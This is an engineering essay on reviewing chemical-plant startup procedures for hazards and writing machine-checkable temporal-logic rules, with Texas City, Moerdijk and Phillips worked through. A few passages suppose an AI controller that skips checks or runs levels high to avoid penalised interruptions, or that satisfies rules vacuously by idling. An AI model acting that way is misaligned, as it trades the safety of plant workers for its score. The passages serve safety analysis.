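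Reviewers look for mistakes at each step because mistakes are likely. Bridges and Clark put the chance of an error at more than 1 in 100 per task when people follow a procedure, rising to 1 in 10 when they are tired, rushed and out of practice. If a startup has 30 tasks and the errors are independent, 1 in 100 per task gives a 26% chance of at least one error, and 1 in 10 gives 96%. A specification therefore can't treat errors as rare.

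### Blocking the olefin feed after cooling water fails

Bridges and Clark print the worksheet that applies the two questions to one critical step in an alkylation unit. The unit's reactors combine olefins (reactive hydrocarbons) with other molecules to make a petrol component, using hydrofluoric acid as the catalyst. Cooling water removes the heat of the reaction. In step 2 of the emergency procedure for a cooling water failure, the crew shuts off ("blocks in") the olefin feed to each of two reactors at the flow control valves.

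| Deviation and cause | Consequence | Main safeguards | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not performed: the crew misses one reactor after a miscommunication, or its valve sticks or leaks | Olefin keeps entering an uncooled reactor, with a possible runaway reaction, overfilling and high pressure | Temperature, pressure and level alarms; flow reading on the feed line; sound of flow at the valve | None |
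| Not performed: the bypass around the control valve stays open or leaks. The procedure doesn't mention it | The same | The same alarms, and training to check bypasses. The flow meter would probably miss a small flow | None |
| Not performed: the control room never commands the valve closed, because the step says "block in" and not "close" | The valve may open fully at restart and admit too much feed | Training | Use common terms in all procedures |
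| Performed wrong: the crew closes the valves while the feed pump is still running | The pump pushes against a closed line, its seal may fail, and a small fire may follow | Step 3 says to stop the pump, and crews usually do that first | Move step 3 ahead of step 2 |
| Performed wrong: the field operator closes the block valves on both sides of the control valve | Trapped liquid warms, expands and may damage the valve | Training to close only one | None |

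The clearest finding, in the fourth row, is that the procedure had two steps in the wrong order. Operators had kept the plant safe by ignoring the written order and stopping the pump first. A controller that followed the procedure as written would make the mistake they had been avoiding. A controller trained on records of past shutdowns might learn the safe order, but nobody could confirm that from the procedure.

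The second row matters more for a specification than for the original team. The team accepted the missing bypass step because training covers it and several alarms would sound. Software doesn't receive that training, so a controller running this procedure needs "bypass confirmed closed" as an explicit condition. The bypass may well be a hand valve, in which case someone has to go and close it.

The worksheet leaves out the case where the crew performs the step correctly but ten minutes late. Its definition of "performed wrong" covers too much, too little, the wrong component and the wrong order, but not speed, whereas the full guide-word set includes "too slowly" under "less". Once cooling is lost, the time left to stop the feed is probably the most important number in the procedure. The full set seems worth the extra time for steps that admit fuel, heat or reactive material, or that shut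 them off in an emergency. The team should also write down the deadline so that a rule about lateness can use it.

### The reviews at Phillips and ExxonMobil

The standard example of a complete review comes from the Phillips 66 polyethylene complex in Pasadena, Texas, which an explosion destroyed in 1989. The settlement with the US government required a hazard analysis of all modes of operation in the rebuilt plants. In 1991–92, a team carried out an ordinary HAZOP of about 200 sections of the first rebuilt plant. It then applied the seven guide words to each of the about 700 startup, shutdown and online maintenance steps that changed the state of the system.

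The ordinary HAZOP took 3.5 weeks of meetings. Reviewing the procedures took 2.5 weeks at 40 hours a week, or about eight and a half minutes a step. Many of the resulting changes were to equipment rather than wording. According to *Lessons Learned from Scenarios Found during PHA of Startup, Shutdown, and Online* (Bridges and Bridges, 2020), the team recommended about 15% more automatic safety functions solely for these modes, and 7% of the relief valves were too small for situations that arise only in startup.

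Phillips also had to commission a numerical study of human error for the maintenance task behind the 1989 explosion. The study led to almost no changes beyond those the guide words had already produced, which Bridges and Clark take as confirming the method. However, William Bridges led the hazard analyses and is an author of all three papers from his firm used here, so this is a practitioner's account of his own work.

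US plants must repeat their hazard analysis at least every five years. ExxonMobil found that an ordinary HAZOP turned up little new after two or three rounds, so it developed a review of transient operations. Ostrowski and Keim describe this review, meant for use after the second round, in their Chemical Processing article.

The team first lists the unit's tasks, reads incident reports and employees' concerns, and keeps only the tasks that could cause a sudden, serious release. It also looks for risky practices that have no procedure. For each sequence of steps, the team then asks whether a deficiency could lead to a higher-consequence outcome. If not, someone marks the margin and the team moves on. Otherwise, the team asks the same question about each step in the sequence and discusses in detail only the steps where the answer is yes.

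For that discussion the team has 20 guide words that serve mostly as reminders. They include "who" (does the step need two people, and does the procedure name them?), "what" (does the procedure state the aim, so that the crew can adapt?), "when" (is another crew working on a connected part of the unit?) and "how long" (must a purge or stirring continue for a set time?). ExxonMobil's words are more often about whether an instruction is good enough to follow, whereas Bridges and Clark's describe ways of departing from it. "When" is especially useful for linked units, because one crew can follow its procedure correctly while another pressurises equipment that the first has open.

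By late 2008, ExxonMobil had analysed about 1,200 findings from 27 of these studies, or roughly 44 per study. Ostrowski and Keim say the findings were significant and included new hardware as well as better procedures. They don't say how many concerned serious hazards rather than minor faults such as a missing caution box, so the total shows that the procedures could be improved in many ways, but not how much safer the plants became.

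### How much an ordinary review misses

Bridges and Bridges say that an ordinary HAZOP with an added startup prompt catches only 5 to 10% of the scenarios unique to startup, shutdown and online maintenance. Their firm, Process Improvement Institute (PII), sells the more thorough review, and they don't show the count behind the figure. It also doesn't quite match the figures in PII's earlier papers. In 2011, Bridges and Clark wrote that hazard analyses miss perhaps 60 to 80% of non-routine scenarios, which implies they find 20 to 40%, although they too gave 10% for the added prompt.

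The firm's case studies do show that a step-by-step review adds useful recommendations. At an ethylene plant in Saudi Arabia in 2019, the procedure review took five of the 19 meeting days and produced 42 of the 122 recommendations. Many only corrected the wording or order of steps, but 14 dealt with high-risk consequences. At a larger olefins unit, the procedure review took a quarter of the meeting time and produced 130 of the 282 safety recommendations. The evidence is much weaker for the claim that such reviews account for 50 to 80% of total risk reduction, because that figure rests on the teams' own estimates of accidents that haven't happened.

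At the ethylene plant, the crew had to pressurise two refrigeration systems with vapour before admitting liquid. If liquid entered first, the temperature could fall to −40 °C in one system and −89 °C in the other, and the ordinary carbon steel turns brittle below −29 °C. Only the procedure prevented this, so the team recommended automatic valves to keep the liquid out until several instruments confirmed the pressure. In a reactor at the same plant, operators raised the temperature by hand at 1 °C every five minutes, with no adequate protection against a runaway reaction if they heated it too fast.

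Evidence from outside the firm confirms the gap but doesn't establish its size. Clarke, whose employer insures against such losses, also finds that HAZOPs at many plants concentrate on steady operation. One of his cases is the 2004 explosion at Formosa Plastics in Illiopolis, Illinois, which killed five people. An operator cleaning one reactor apparently went to the wrong one, which was in production, and overrode the interlock on its bottom valve. The guide word "other than" covers this kind of error, but neither of the plant's two hazard analyses had addressed cleaning. Investigators study plants where something has gone wrong, so their reports can't show how many scenarios ordinary reviews find in time.

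*Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes how Denmark's Risø National Laboratory and the manufacturer Grindsted Products applied several methods to a new batch distillation unit for a methanol mixture. The ordinary HAZOP took 36 person-hours (three people for two six-hour days), and a separate analysis of possible errors in the operating procedure took another 24 (two people for two days). Even so, the initial analysis overlooked the need for some safety equipment, which was installed only after checks during commissioning.

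Taylor and colleagues define two measures that any such claim should report. Completeness is the share of potential sources of risk that the analysis found, and discrimination is the share of the sources it found that turned out to be real. Completeness is hard to measure because it requires knowing what everyone missed. They suggest comparing the results with a method that covers a closed list exhaustively, with accidents at similar plants, or with the plant's later operating experience.

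Another approach, borrowed from counting wildlife, uses two independent teams. If one finds $n_1$ scenarios, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose an ordinary HAZOP finds 12 startup scenarios, a separate team reviewing the procedure finds 40, and eight are the same. The estimated total is then 12 × 40 / 8 = 60 scenarios, of which the ordinary HAZOP found 20%. Both teams will tend to spot the obvious hazards, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. PII's case studies can't supply these numbers because the team reviewing the procedure already knew what the ordinary HAZOP had found. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, conclude that existing methods, including HAZOP, do not guarantee completeness, so even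 the procedure review will probably miss some scenarios.

### STPA and what the controller believes

A procedure HAZOP needs a procedure to work from, but system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, starts from the controller, which can be a person, a program or a manager. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes four stages. Analysts first list the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who or what can command each piece of equipment and what feedback comes back. Next, they identify control actions that could be unsafe. Finally, they work out how each could come about.

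STPA recognises four kinds of unsafe control action, which the alkylation unit and a purge can illustrate:

- The controller doesn't give a command that safety requires. Cooling fails and the olefin valves stay open.
- It gives a command that creates a hazard. It opens the feed valve while the reactor has no cooling.
- It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order. It closes the valves before stopping the pump, or ten minutes after the cooling fails.
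- It stops a continuing action too soon or keeps it up too long. The nitrogen purge ends while the vessel still holds too much methane.

The last two deal directly with timing and duration, which are easy to miss in the two-question HAZOP. The second also covers commands that no procedure contains, and a learned controller can produce many of these.

Leveson's central idea is that a controller acts on its model of the plant, and that the model can be wrong while every component works as designed. Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, during a restart after a catalyst change. The crew was warming the reactors with ethylbenzene. Earlier tests had shown that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, and everyone still believed this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed. The two reacted and produced gas. A protection system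 then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as designed, and the pressure rose further. The operators thought the startup was going too slowly and added heat. The process control system was almost no help to them, because Shell had configured it for normal operation.

In a procedure HAZOP, the team would have asked what happens if the crew applies more heat, but if the team shared the belief about the catalyst, it would probably have answered "nothing serious". In an STPA, the team would have asked what the operators and designers believed and how they would learn that it was no longer true. The second question is better, but answering it still requires a chemist.

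Leveson describes a controlled comparison of HAZOP and STPA, published by Kamran Jamal and colleagues in 2022, on a system that removed carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. An experienced HAZOP team had produced 436 actions before the plant started running, but missed that a seal-gas supply valve had to close when a downstream reactor tripped, an omission that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that did not know about the fire, and saw only information from before startup, identified the causes and the corrective actions. It had fewer than half as many people and less than half the time, so it used under a quarter of the person-hours.

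The result is impressive, but it is a single case, and Leveson has an obvious interest in it. The comparison also used a plant where the HAZOP was already known to have missed something. A fair comparison would include plants where the HAZOP caught a hazard that STPA might have missed. The result also doesn't show how STPA compares with a step-by-step procedure HAZOP, because Leveson describes a HAZOP of the process design. For a startup specification, STPA and a procedure HAZOP seem complementary. STPA can establish which commands need constraints, and analysts can then use the HAZOP guide words to test the written steps, including manual ones.

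### When software performs the step

The guide words still apply when an AI controller carries out the procedure, but several of them point to different causes. The biggest change is to "skip", since tiredness no longer explains a missed step. A controller can leave out a step because it has misjudged the mode. If it mistakes a hot hold for the last hour of heating up, it may treat the early steps as done. It may also record a step as complete once it has issued the command, even though the valve has stuck. Instead of asking why someone would forget a step, the team should ask what the controller would have to infer about the plant to leave it out, and which reading could lead to that inference.

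"Out of sequence" changes in a similar way. A person may start a step early to save time, whereas software does so when the condition for that step is met too soon, perhaps because cold, heavy liquid has raised a level reading. "More" and "less" include errors of units and scaling. "Too fast" deserves special attention because a program can make in one second a sequence of valve movements that would take an operator ten minutes. "Other than" is more likely to result from a signal wired or named wrongly than from an operator confusing two similar handles side by side. "As well as" becomes much broader for a learned controller, which may combine the required action with another that nobody anticipated.

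Identical copies of a controller will also make the same mistake whenever the same conditions return, whereas operators on different shifts may make different ones. A team that rates a deviation as unlikely because people rarely do it can't use that rating for software.

Bridges and Clark tell teams not to analyse steps that begin with "check", "verify" or "ensure", because these will appear as safeguards against errors in other steps. This rule needs changing for an AI controller, because a check is often the permissive that releases the next action. If the check reads the wrong instrument or an old value, the plant can move on when it shouldn't. For each check, the team should ask what happens if it passes when it should fail, or fails when it should pass.

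The guide words keep their original meaning for work in the field, where people will still connect hoses, insert solid plates, open hand valves and drain low points. The Risø distillation unit combined automatic and manual steps. A programmed controller ran its sequences, but to empty the feed tank someone had to press a switch at the tank and then another in the control room. This gave the operator a chance to see that a container was connected. Taylor and colleagues note that the reverse order could be dangerous if a switch failed. An AI controller could take over the second switch, but it would depend completely on the operator having checked the container before pressing the first. At Illiopolis, a controller told that the crew was ready to drain the reactor could not have detected that the operator was at the wrong one.

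### Automating the review itself

A step-by-step review is repetitive and slow, so researchers have tried for decades to automate parts of it. In 2017, Cameron and colleagues judged that attempts to semi-automate HAZOP were still not fully satisfactory. Language models make one part of the job much easier. They can split a written procedure into actions and draft possible causes and consequences for every guide word, without anyone first building a formal model of the plant.

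A useful test of such an assistant would have to report both of Taylor's measures, completeness and discrimination. Applying seven guide words to the 700 steps at Phillips gives 4,900 questions. If a model proposed two scenarios for each, the team would have 9,800 entries to judge. At a minute each, that would take 163 hours, whereas the original meetings took 100. High completeness would then be of little use without good discrimination. A model that proposed 900 scenarios, most of them real, could save a lot of time, provided someone had measured what it left out.

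Giving the model a procedure from before the Texas City or Bhopal accident and checking whether it finds the cause would prove very little, because the investigation reports are public and the model has probably read them. The fertiliser plant comparison suggests a better test, in which the model and a human team work from the same documents to review an unpublished procedure containing a flaw that the plant's owner discovered later.

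Even a model that did well on that test should only draft the analysis and leave the decisions to people. Much of what a procedure HAZOP finds comes from operators' knowledge, such as the fact that crews stop the pump before closing the valves, regardless of the written procedure. If the same kind of model also runs the plant, the same error about the process could appear both in the controller and in the review meant to catch it.

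## Writing rules about order and timing that a machine can check

A procedure HAZOP identifies which steps must come first, how quickly some of them must happen, and which actions must never overlap. Before software can enforce these requirements, someone has to write them as rules that can be checked definitively while the plant is running. Upper and lower limits are the easiest rules to write, but the example of two furnaces shows that they aren't enough.

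### Two furnaces with the same readings

Two furnaces can give the same readings even though only one is safe to light. In each one, the fuel valve is closed, the fan is blowing air at the same rate, the firebox is at 20 °C and the flame detector shows no flame. The crew at the first furnace has been blowing air through it for ten minutes, so it is safe to light. At the second, the burner failed to light a minute ago and the crew has only just restarted the fan. The firebox still contains fuel gas, so lighting the burner could blow the furnace apart.

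Call the two histories $h_1$ and $h_2$, and let $x(h)$ be the readings that a history leaves behind. Since $x(h_1) = x(h_2)$, it follows that

$$f(x(h_1)) = f(x(h_2))$$

for every rule $f$ that uses only the present readings. A rule that permits lighting permits the explosion, and a rule that forbids it also forbids lighting the safe furnace. Tighter limits don't help, and neither do limits on combinations of readings. A learned controller that sees only these readings has the same problem, however much data its developers train it on.

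A good gas analyser would make the readings differ and may well be worth fitting, but it samples only a few points in the firebox, and the same difficulty arises with every hazard that has no instrument. Some hazards also depend on past conditions that no sensor can measure in the present, such as how long the liquid in an idle column has been hot.

### Remembering the purge

Adding a memory variable $P$ fixes this. $P$ is 1 if the furnace has been purged since the last loss of flame and 0 otherwise. The first furnace is now in state $(x, 1)$ and the second in state $(x, 0)$. "The igniter may be on only if $P = 1$" is an ordinary invariant on this enlarged state, so software can check it from the values at a single moment.

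Someone still has to define exactly when $P$ changes. Its name is slightly wrong, because events other than losing the flame must also set it to 0. One is a failed attempt at lighting, as in the second furnace, which never had a flame to lose. Another is a long wait, because a leaking valve can fill the firebox with fuel again.

A monitor keeps track of all this. It can be a small state machine, which is always in one of a few states and moves between them when the readings change. For the furnace, with illustrative times, it needs five:

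| State | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Unpurged | Air flow reaches its minimum with the fuel valve closed | Purging |
| Purging | Air flow drops, or the fuel valve opens | Unpurged |
| Purging | Five minutes pass | Purged |
| Purged | Air flow drops, or 30 minutes pass | Unpurged |
| Purged | The igniter comes on and the fuel valve opens | Lighting |
| Lighting | The detector sees a flame within 10 seconds | Lit |
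| Lighting | Ten seconds pass without a flame | Unpurged |
| Lit | The flame goes out or the crew shuts off the fuel | Unpurged |

The safety rule then allows the fuel valve to be open only in the last two states, Lighting and Lit. After a power failure, the monitor has to restart in Unpurged because it has lost its record of what happened.

The same construction works in general. If $q_k$ is the monitor's state at step $k$, and $\delta$ is the table of moves, then

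$$q_{k+1} = \delta(q_k, x_k),$$

and a sequence rule on $x$ becomes an invariant on the pair $(x, q)$. The memory can also hold numbers. The running total of a column's contents is one such number, and a heating-rate rule needs the last few minutes of temperatures. A rule without a deadline does not fit. "The outlet must eventually open" can't be broken at any particular moment, since the outlet might still open tomorrow, so the specification has to give a time.

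Plants already use simple memory variables. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes the interlocks on the cooling system of a particle detector filled with liquid argon. A "full stop" shuts down a pump and keeps it off until a person acknowledges the fault, even if the fault has cleared, which requires one bit of memory. A "temporary stop" ends by itself when the condition disappears, so it needs no memory.

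*Contract-based Verification of Digital Twins* (2025) gives another example, an alarm on a wood-fired boiler. The alarm sounds if the temperature leaves the range from 130 to 160 °C, but only after it has reached the ideal range once. This startup override has a defined end, so nobody has to remember to switch the alarm back on.

A monitor's memory also carries over when the crew changes. At Texas City in 2005, the operator who filled the column overnight did not use the written procedure or record which steps he had completed, according to the CSB. The day crew resumed the startup without knowing exactly how far it had progressed. A monitor would have kept that record as a by-product of checking the rules.

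### Five templates

Temporal logic can express such rules compactly, and most of the rules a startup needs follow a few templates. In the table, $\mathbf{G}$ means "always", $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some time from now on", $\mathbf{O}$ means "at some time up to now" and $\mathbf{H}$ means "throughout the past". A subscript such as $[0,d]$ limits the operator to a period of length $d$.

| Template | In words | In symbols |
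|---|---|---|
| A before B | B happens only if A has already happened | $\mathbf{G}(B \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,A)$ |
| B within a time of A | Whenever A happens, B follows within $d$ | $\mathbf{G}(A \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,d]}\,B)$ |
| Condition held for a duration | B happens only if C has been true for the whole of the last $d$ | $\mathbf{G}(B \rightarrow \mathbf{H}_{[0,d]}\,C)$ |
| Never A while B | A and B are never true together | $\mathbf{G}\,\neg(A \wedge B)$ |
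| Rate below a bound | $x$ rises by no more than $rw$ in any period of length $w$ | $\mathbf{G}(x(t) - x(t-w) \le rw)$ |

The first template has a trap in it. A purge that took place last year satisfies "purge before ignition", because $\mathbf{O}$ never forgets. The furnace needs the operator $\mathbf{S}$, "since":

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{ignite} \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{reset}\;\mathbf{S}\;\text{purged})\big).$$

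In words, the crew may light the burner only if a purge has finished and no event has cancelled it since. This condition is the memory variable $P$ written as a formula.

The boiler contracts include two more of these templates. The alarm must sound if no wood arrives within 60 seconds of a request, and the burner must not request wood while it already holds more than the minimum. *Querying Log Data with Metric Temporal Logic (Technical Report)* (2017) nests several time windows to recognise how a turbine stopped. In a normal stop, the power drops first, the flame goes out within two minutes, and the rotor then slows in two stages, each with a time limit. A normal start within an hour of such a stop counts as a normal restart. A chemical plant could use the same idea to distinguish a restart after a planned shutdown from a restart after a trip, which needs to begin differently.

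The logic has to run on the plant's own equipment, usually a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that reads its inputs and works out its outputs in a cycle repeated many times a second. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) therefore counts time in these cycles. Its templates require an event to occur at least once in the next $m$ cycles, in every one or in none, and it gives the example of protecting a pump whose tank is short of water. At ten cycles a second, a 15-minute deadline is 9,000 cycles.

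Limits that depend on the operating mode can be written the same way. In *A Survey of Static Formal Methods for Building Dependable Industrial Automation Systems*, Sinha, Patil and colleagues (2019) separate static safety requirements, which must hold in every state, from dynamic ones, which apply only in certain states. Templates translate both kinds into temporal logic. The survey covers 123 works on checking a system before it is complete, but Sinha and colleagues consider monitoring during operation equally important because engineers can't finish every analysis beforehand.

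### How close a rule came to failing

A yes-or-no answer is of limited use to a controller that wants to stay away from trouble. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies temporal logic to measured quantities, and it can also give each rule a margin of satisfaction, usually called its robustness. The margin $\rho$ follows from a few definitions:

$$\rho(x \le u) = u - x, \qquad \rho(A \wedge B) = \min(\rho_A, \rho_B),$$

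$$\rho(\mathbf{G}_{[0,d]}A) = \min_{[0,d]} \rho_A, \qquad \rho(\mathbf{F}_{[0,d]}A) = \max_{[0,d]} \rho_A.$$

The margin for an "always" rule is the smallest margin at any moment the rule covers, and for an "eventually" rule it is the largest. If the pressure must stay below 1.3 bar during a purge and peaks at 1.25, the margin is 0.05 bar. If the outlet flow must reach 15 cubic metres an hour before a deadline and never gets above 12, the margin is −3 cubic metres an hour. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states as a theorem that a run with a positive margin satisfied the rule and a run with a negative margin broke it. A margin of zero is inconclusive, according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026).

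For deadlines, a margin in minutes is often more useful than one in cubic metres. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023) distinguishes space robustness, which concerns errors in the values, from time robustness, which concerns shifts in the timing of events. If an outlet must open within 15 minutes and opens after 14, it has a minute to spare, however large the flow then becomes.

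The minimum of two margins in different units, such as 0.05 bar and 8 °C, is meaningless until someone puts both on a common scale, for example by dividing each by the width of its allowed range. A margin is also only as accurate as the measurement it is calculated from. At Texas City, the level reading fell from 97% to 79% between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m. as the column filled, so the margin below the top of the instrument's range grew from 3 percentage points to 21.

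A monitor also has to judge a startup still in progress. Ten minutes into a 15-minute deadline, with the outlet still closed, the crew has neither met the rule nor broken it. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) defines margins for such partial records. The controller should treat "undecided" as a separate result and show the time remaining, because a warning at minute ten gives the crew five minutes to act before the violation. Tools such as *RTAMT* (2025) provide monitors that calculate robustness while a system runs, so engineers don't have to program all of this by hand.

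### From guide words to rules

Once a team has reviewed a procedure, its guide words point fairly directly to the templates. The rules here are for the illustrative column.

| What the team found | Template | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped, and a later step depends on it | A before B | Leak test before feed enters |
| Skipped, and nothing follows it | B within a time of A | Steam closed within one minute of a cooling failure |
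| Out of sequence | A before B | Product route confirmed before heating |
| Too fast | Rate below a bound | No more than 5 °C in any ten minutes |
| Too short | Condition held for a duration | Oxygen below 7% for five minutes before feed enters |
| Too long or too late | B within a time of A | Filling ends within 25 minutes of feed starting |
| As well as | Never A while B | No interlock bypass while steam is on |

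"Skip" needs two templates, an order rule and a deadline. An order rule detects a missing step only when the next one begins. In an emergency there may be no next step, and then only a deadline would detect the omission.

No template covers "other than", the use of the wrong item. The best substitute is probably to check that each command has its expected effect, for example that nitrogen flow rises within 30 seconds of a command to open the nitrogen valve. This check would have detected the mistake at Delaware City, where the valve supplied mostly butane, but only after some butane had come out. Templates also cannot supply a step that the whole team failed to think of.

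### Rules for the Texas City column

The Texas City startup makes a good worked example because CSB published the flows and levels by the minute. The column was 12.5 feet wide inside. With 20,000 barrels a day entering, at 5.615 cubic feet to the barrel, and nothing leaving, the level should rise by

$$\frac{20{,}000 \times 5.615}{24 \times \pi \times 6.25^2} \approx 38 \text{ feet an hour}.$$

This fits CSB's reconstruction well at first. The level rose from 13 feet at 9:51 a.m., when feed resumed, to 67 feet at 11:16, which is also 38 feet an hour. After that it rose faster, at about 50 feet an hour, mainly because the liquid expanded as it warmed.

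EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* reports that BP's own investigators considered one mistake instrumental in the accident: the crews kept feeding and heating the column without sending heavy product to storage. A rule that the outlet must open before feed enters would not have caught this, because at 9:40 the operator opened the outlet valve for three minutes, with flow at 12,000 barrels a day, before closing it again. A rule requiring some outlet flow during feeding would also have missed it, because the faulty meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day with the valve shut.

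A better rule compares the two flows. Let $F$ be the feed, $B$ the outlet flow and $L$ the level reading:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\mathbf{H}_{[0,15\text{ min}]}(F > 0 \wedge L > 50\%) \rightarrow B \ge F/2\big).$$

Once the column has taken feed for 15 minutes with the level above 50%, the flow out of the bottom must be at least half the feed rate. Half is reasonable because heavy product normally made up about 60% of the feed. The level condition allows the crew to fill an empty column with the outlet closed. After the morning restart, this rule would have fired at 10:06.

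A second rule keeps a running balance of the liquid flowing in and out, and stops the feed when the calculated contents reach the equivalent of 20 feet of liquid. If the monitor starts from the level reading of 97%, or 8.9 feet, and subtracts the false outlet flow, it calculates a rise of 30 feet an hour and stops the feed at about 10:13. If it has instead kept a total since the night shift, it starts from about 13 feet and stops the feed at 10:04. The startup procedure did not tell operators to calculate a balance or explain how. Britain's Health and Safety Executive had already recommended that control systems display a balance where appropriate, after the 1994 explosion at Texaco's plant in Milford Haven.

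The balance is useful for detecting that something is wrong, but it doesn't reliably predict when the column will overflow. At a constant 38 feet an hour, the liquid would have reached the top of the 170-foot column just before 2 p.m. Because of the heating, it got there at 1:14, so the limit has to be far below the top.

The procedure limited heating to 50 °F an hour, but the temperature rose 219 °F from 10 a.m. to 1 p.m., an average of 73 °F an hour. If the temperature had risen steadily, a rule that allowed a rise of no more than 50 °F within any hour would have triggered an alarm at about 10:41. The crew lit more burners at 11:16 and increased the fuel at 11:50, so the early heating was probably slower and the alarm would have come later. It would still have come by 1 p.m., because a rise of 219 °F over three hours must exceed 50 °F in at least one of them.

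The last rule treats the level as unknown once the reading goes above 95%, and stops the feed until someone has confirmed the level another way. It would have stopped the feed during the night. By 11:16 the reading was back at 93%, although the column held 67 feet of liquid. A rule based only on the current reading would have cleared while the column overfilled, so this one has to stay in force until the check is complete, like the full stop at Fermilab. The monitor can also compare the reading with the balance. With an allowed difference of 2 feet, it would have reported a fault at about 9:55, as the crew was lighting the first burners.

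| Rule | Would have fired | Actual level (feet) | Time before the overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading above 95%, latched | Between 3:09 and 5 a.m. | 9 to 13 | Over 8 hours |
| Reading and balance differ by 2 feet | 9:55 a.m. | 16 | 3 h 19 min |
| Outlet flow at least half the feed | 10:06 a.m. | 23 | 3 h 8 min |
| Calculated level of 20 feet | 10:13 a.m. | 27 | 3 h 1 min |
| Heating rate, if steady | 10:41 a.m. | 45 | 2 h 33 min |

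For comparison, the pressure alarm that finally got the crew's attention came at 12:41 p.m., with about 140 feet of liquid in the column.

These rules were written with hindsight, but their success doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. With a deadline of an hour instead of 15 minutes, the outlet rule would have fired at 10:51, at about 51 feet. Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* reports that BP put the restart at 9:52, which moves the results by a minute. A more serious weakness is that the outlet rule and the balance rules all use the feed meter. If that meter had stuck at zero, only the heating rule and the limit on the level reading would have been left.

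The rules also differ in how much disruption their false alarms would cause. The level went beyond the instrument's range in 15 of the unit's 19 recorded startups, so the distrust rule would have interrupted at least those 15. BP could have prevented these interruptions by using an instrument that covered more of the column, but relaxing the rule would have brought the original problem back.

BP already had software that recorded when the unit left its operating limits, but according to the CSB, nobody had ever activated the feature that reported deviations to managers. A monitor needs to send its reports to someone, preferably a person who is required to respond.

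### When rules conflict

The operators at Texas City had to keep the column's level low enough for the procedure and high enough for the furnace. The level alarms were set at 35% and 72%. A column in steady running could stay between those limits, but this one didn't during startups. Over the 19 startups, the high alarm came on 65 times and the low alarm nine times. Only one startup kept both the level within the instrument's range and the pressure within its alarm limit.

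Software can find some conflicts from the formulas alone. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) describes a tool that detects rules no behaviour could satisfy and parts of rules that add nothing. But the two level alarms would pass this check. The problem with them comes from how liquid moves in the column, so finding it requires plant records or a plant model.

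When two rules conflict, the specification must define which takes priority. The Texas City furnace had a trip that shut off the fuel when flow through the furnace dropped, so the specification could have enforced the upper limit on level strictly and allowed an occasional furnace trip. Operators preferred to run the level high because a trip would have ended the startup. A controller would have the same incentive if its developers penalised it for interruptions.

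### Rules that pass when nothing happens

A controller can satisfy every rule in the table of templates by leaving the plant idle. "Whenever feed starts, the outlet opens within 15 minutes" is true of a plant where feed never starts. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, and Dokhanchi and colleagues check for it in the formula and in records of test runs. A test report should include how often each rule's trigger occurred. If a rule about cooling failure passed in 500 simulated startups but the cooling never failed, those passes are no evidence that the controller would follow the rule when cooling fails.

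The specification also needs a rule about progress, to rule out doing nothing. For example, the column must reach normal running within 24 hours of the start of purging, or be in a permitted hold state or idle with a recorded reason. This rule must rank below the safety rules, or a controller running late could skip the purge to meet the deadline.

A small slip can also produce a rule that nothing could ever break. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people with a working knowledge of the logic to formalise the requirement that a car exceed a speed of 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and stay above it for 20. One of them joined the two parts with "implies" instead of "and". Applied to a furnace purge, where $p$ means that the air flow is sufficient, the same slip gives

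$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}\big(p \rightarrow \mathbf{G}_{[0,5]}\,p\big).$$

If the air flow is too low at some moment in the first 30 minutes, the implication is true at that moment because its first half is false. If the flow is sufficient for all 30 minutes, the second half is true at the start. The formula is therefore true of every furnace, even one whose fan never ran. The correct version is $\mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,5]}\,p$.

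Reviewers may not notice that a rule is wrong. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether given STL rules would always lead a team to win a simple game of capture the flag. Each person judged 30 cases, choosing from three possible answers, and on average they were right 45% of the time. They did well on valid rules, but on rules that allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Their confidence was almost the same either way. Replacing the symbols with English text or a decision tree made no significant difference. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, though only 13 participants rated themselves as familiar.

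The bias towards approval is worrying because approving an unsafe rule is worse than rejecting a safe one, although process engineers would know their own plant much better than these participants knew their board game. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of a related logic, warns that a tool "will blindly apply" a property its user has misunderstood. According to Siu and colleagues, that study's participants made many mistakes when they turned English into formulas but did fairly well when they turned formulas into English. A plant could therefore have a second engineer translate each formula back into English without seeing the original. Reviewers could also look at sample startups that the rule permits and forbids, which would have exposed the error in the purge formula at once.

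### Conditions that no instrument shows

A rule can be correct but impossible to check. "Keep the level below 20 feet" was such a rule at Texas City, because the instrument only measured up to 9 feet. The specification has to say how the monitor will determine each condition. Without a direct measurement, the monitor can calculate the value from other instruments, as the running balance does, or ask a person to confirm the condition. A person's confirmation needs an expiry time, since a check that nobody is standing near the unit may be out of date within minutes. If neither method works, the monitor should assume the worst case, and the plant may need a new instrument before it can start under that rule.

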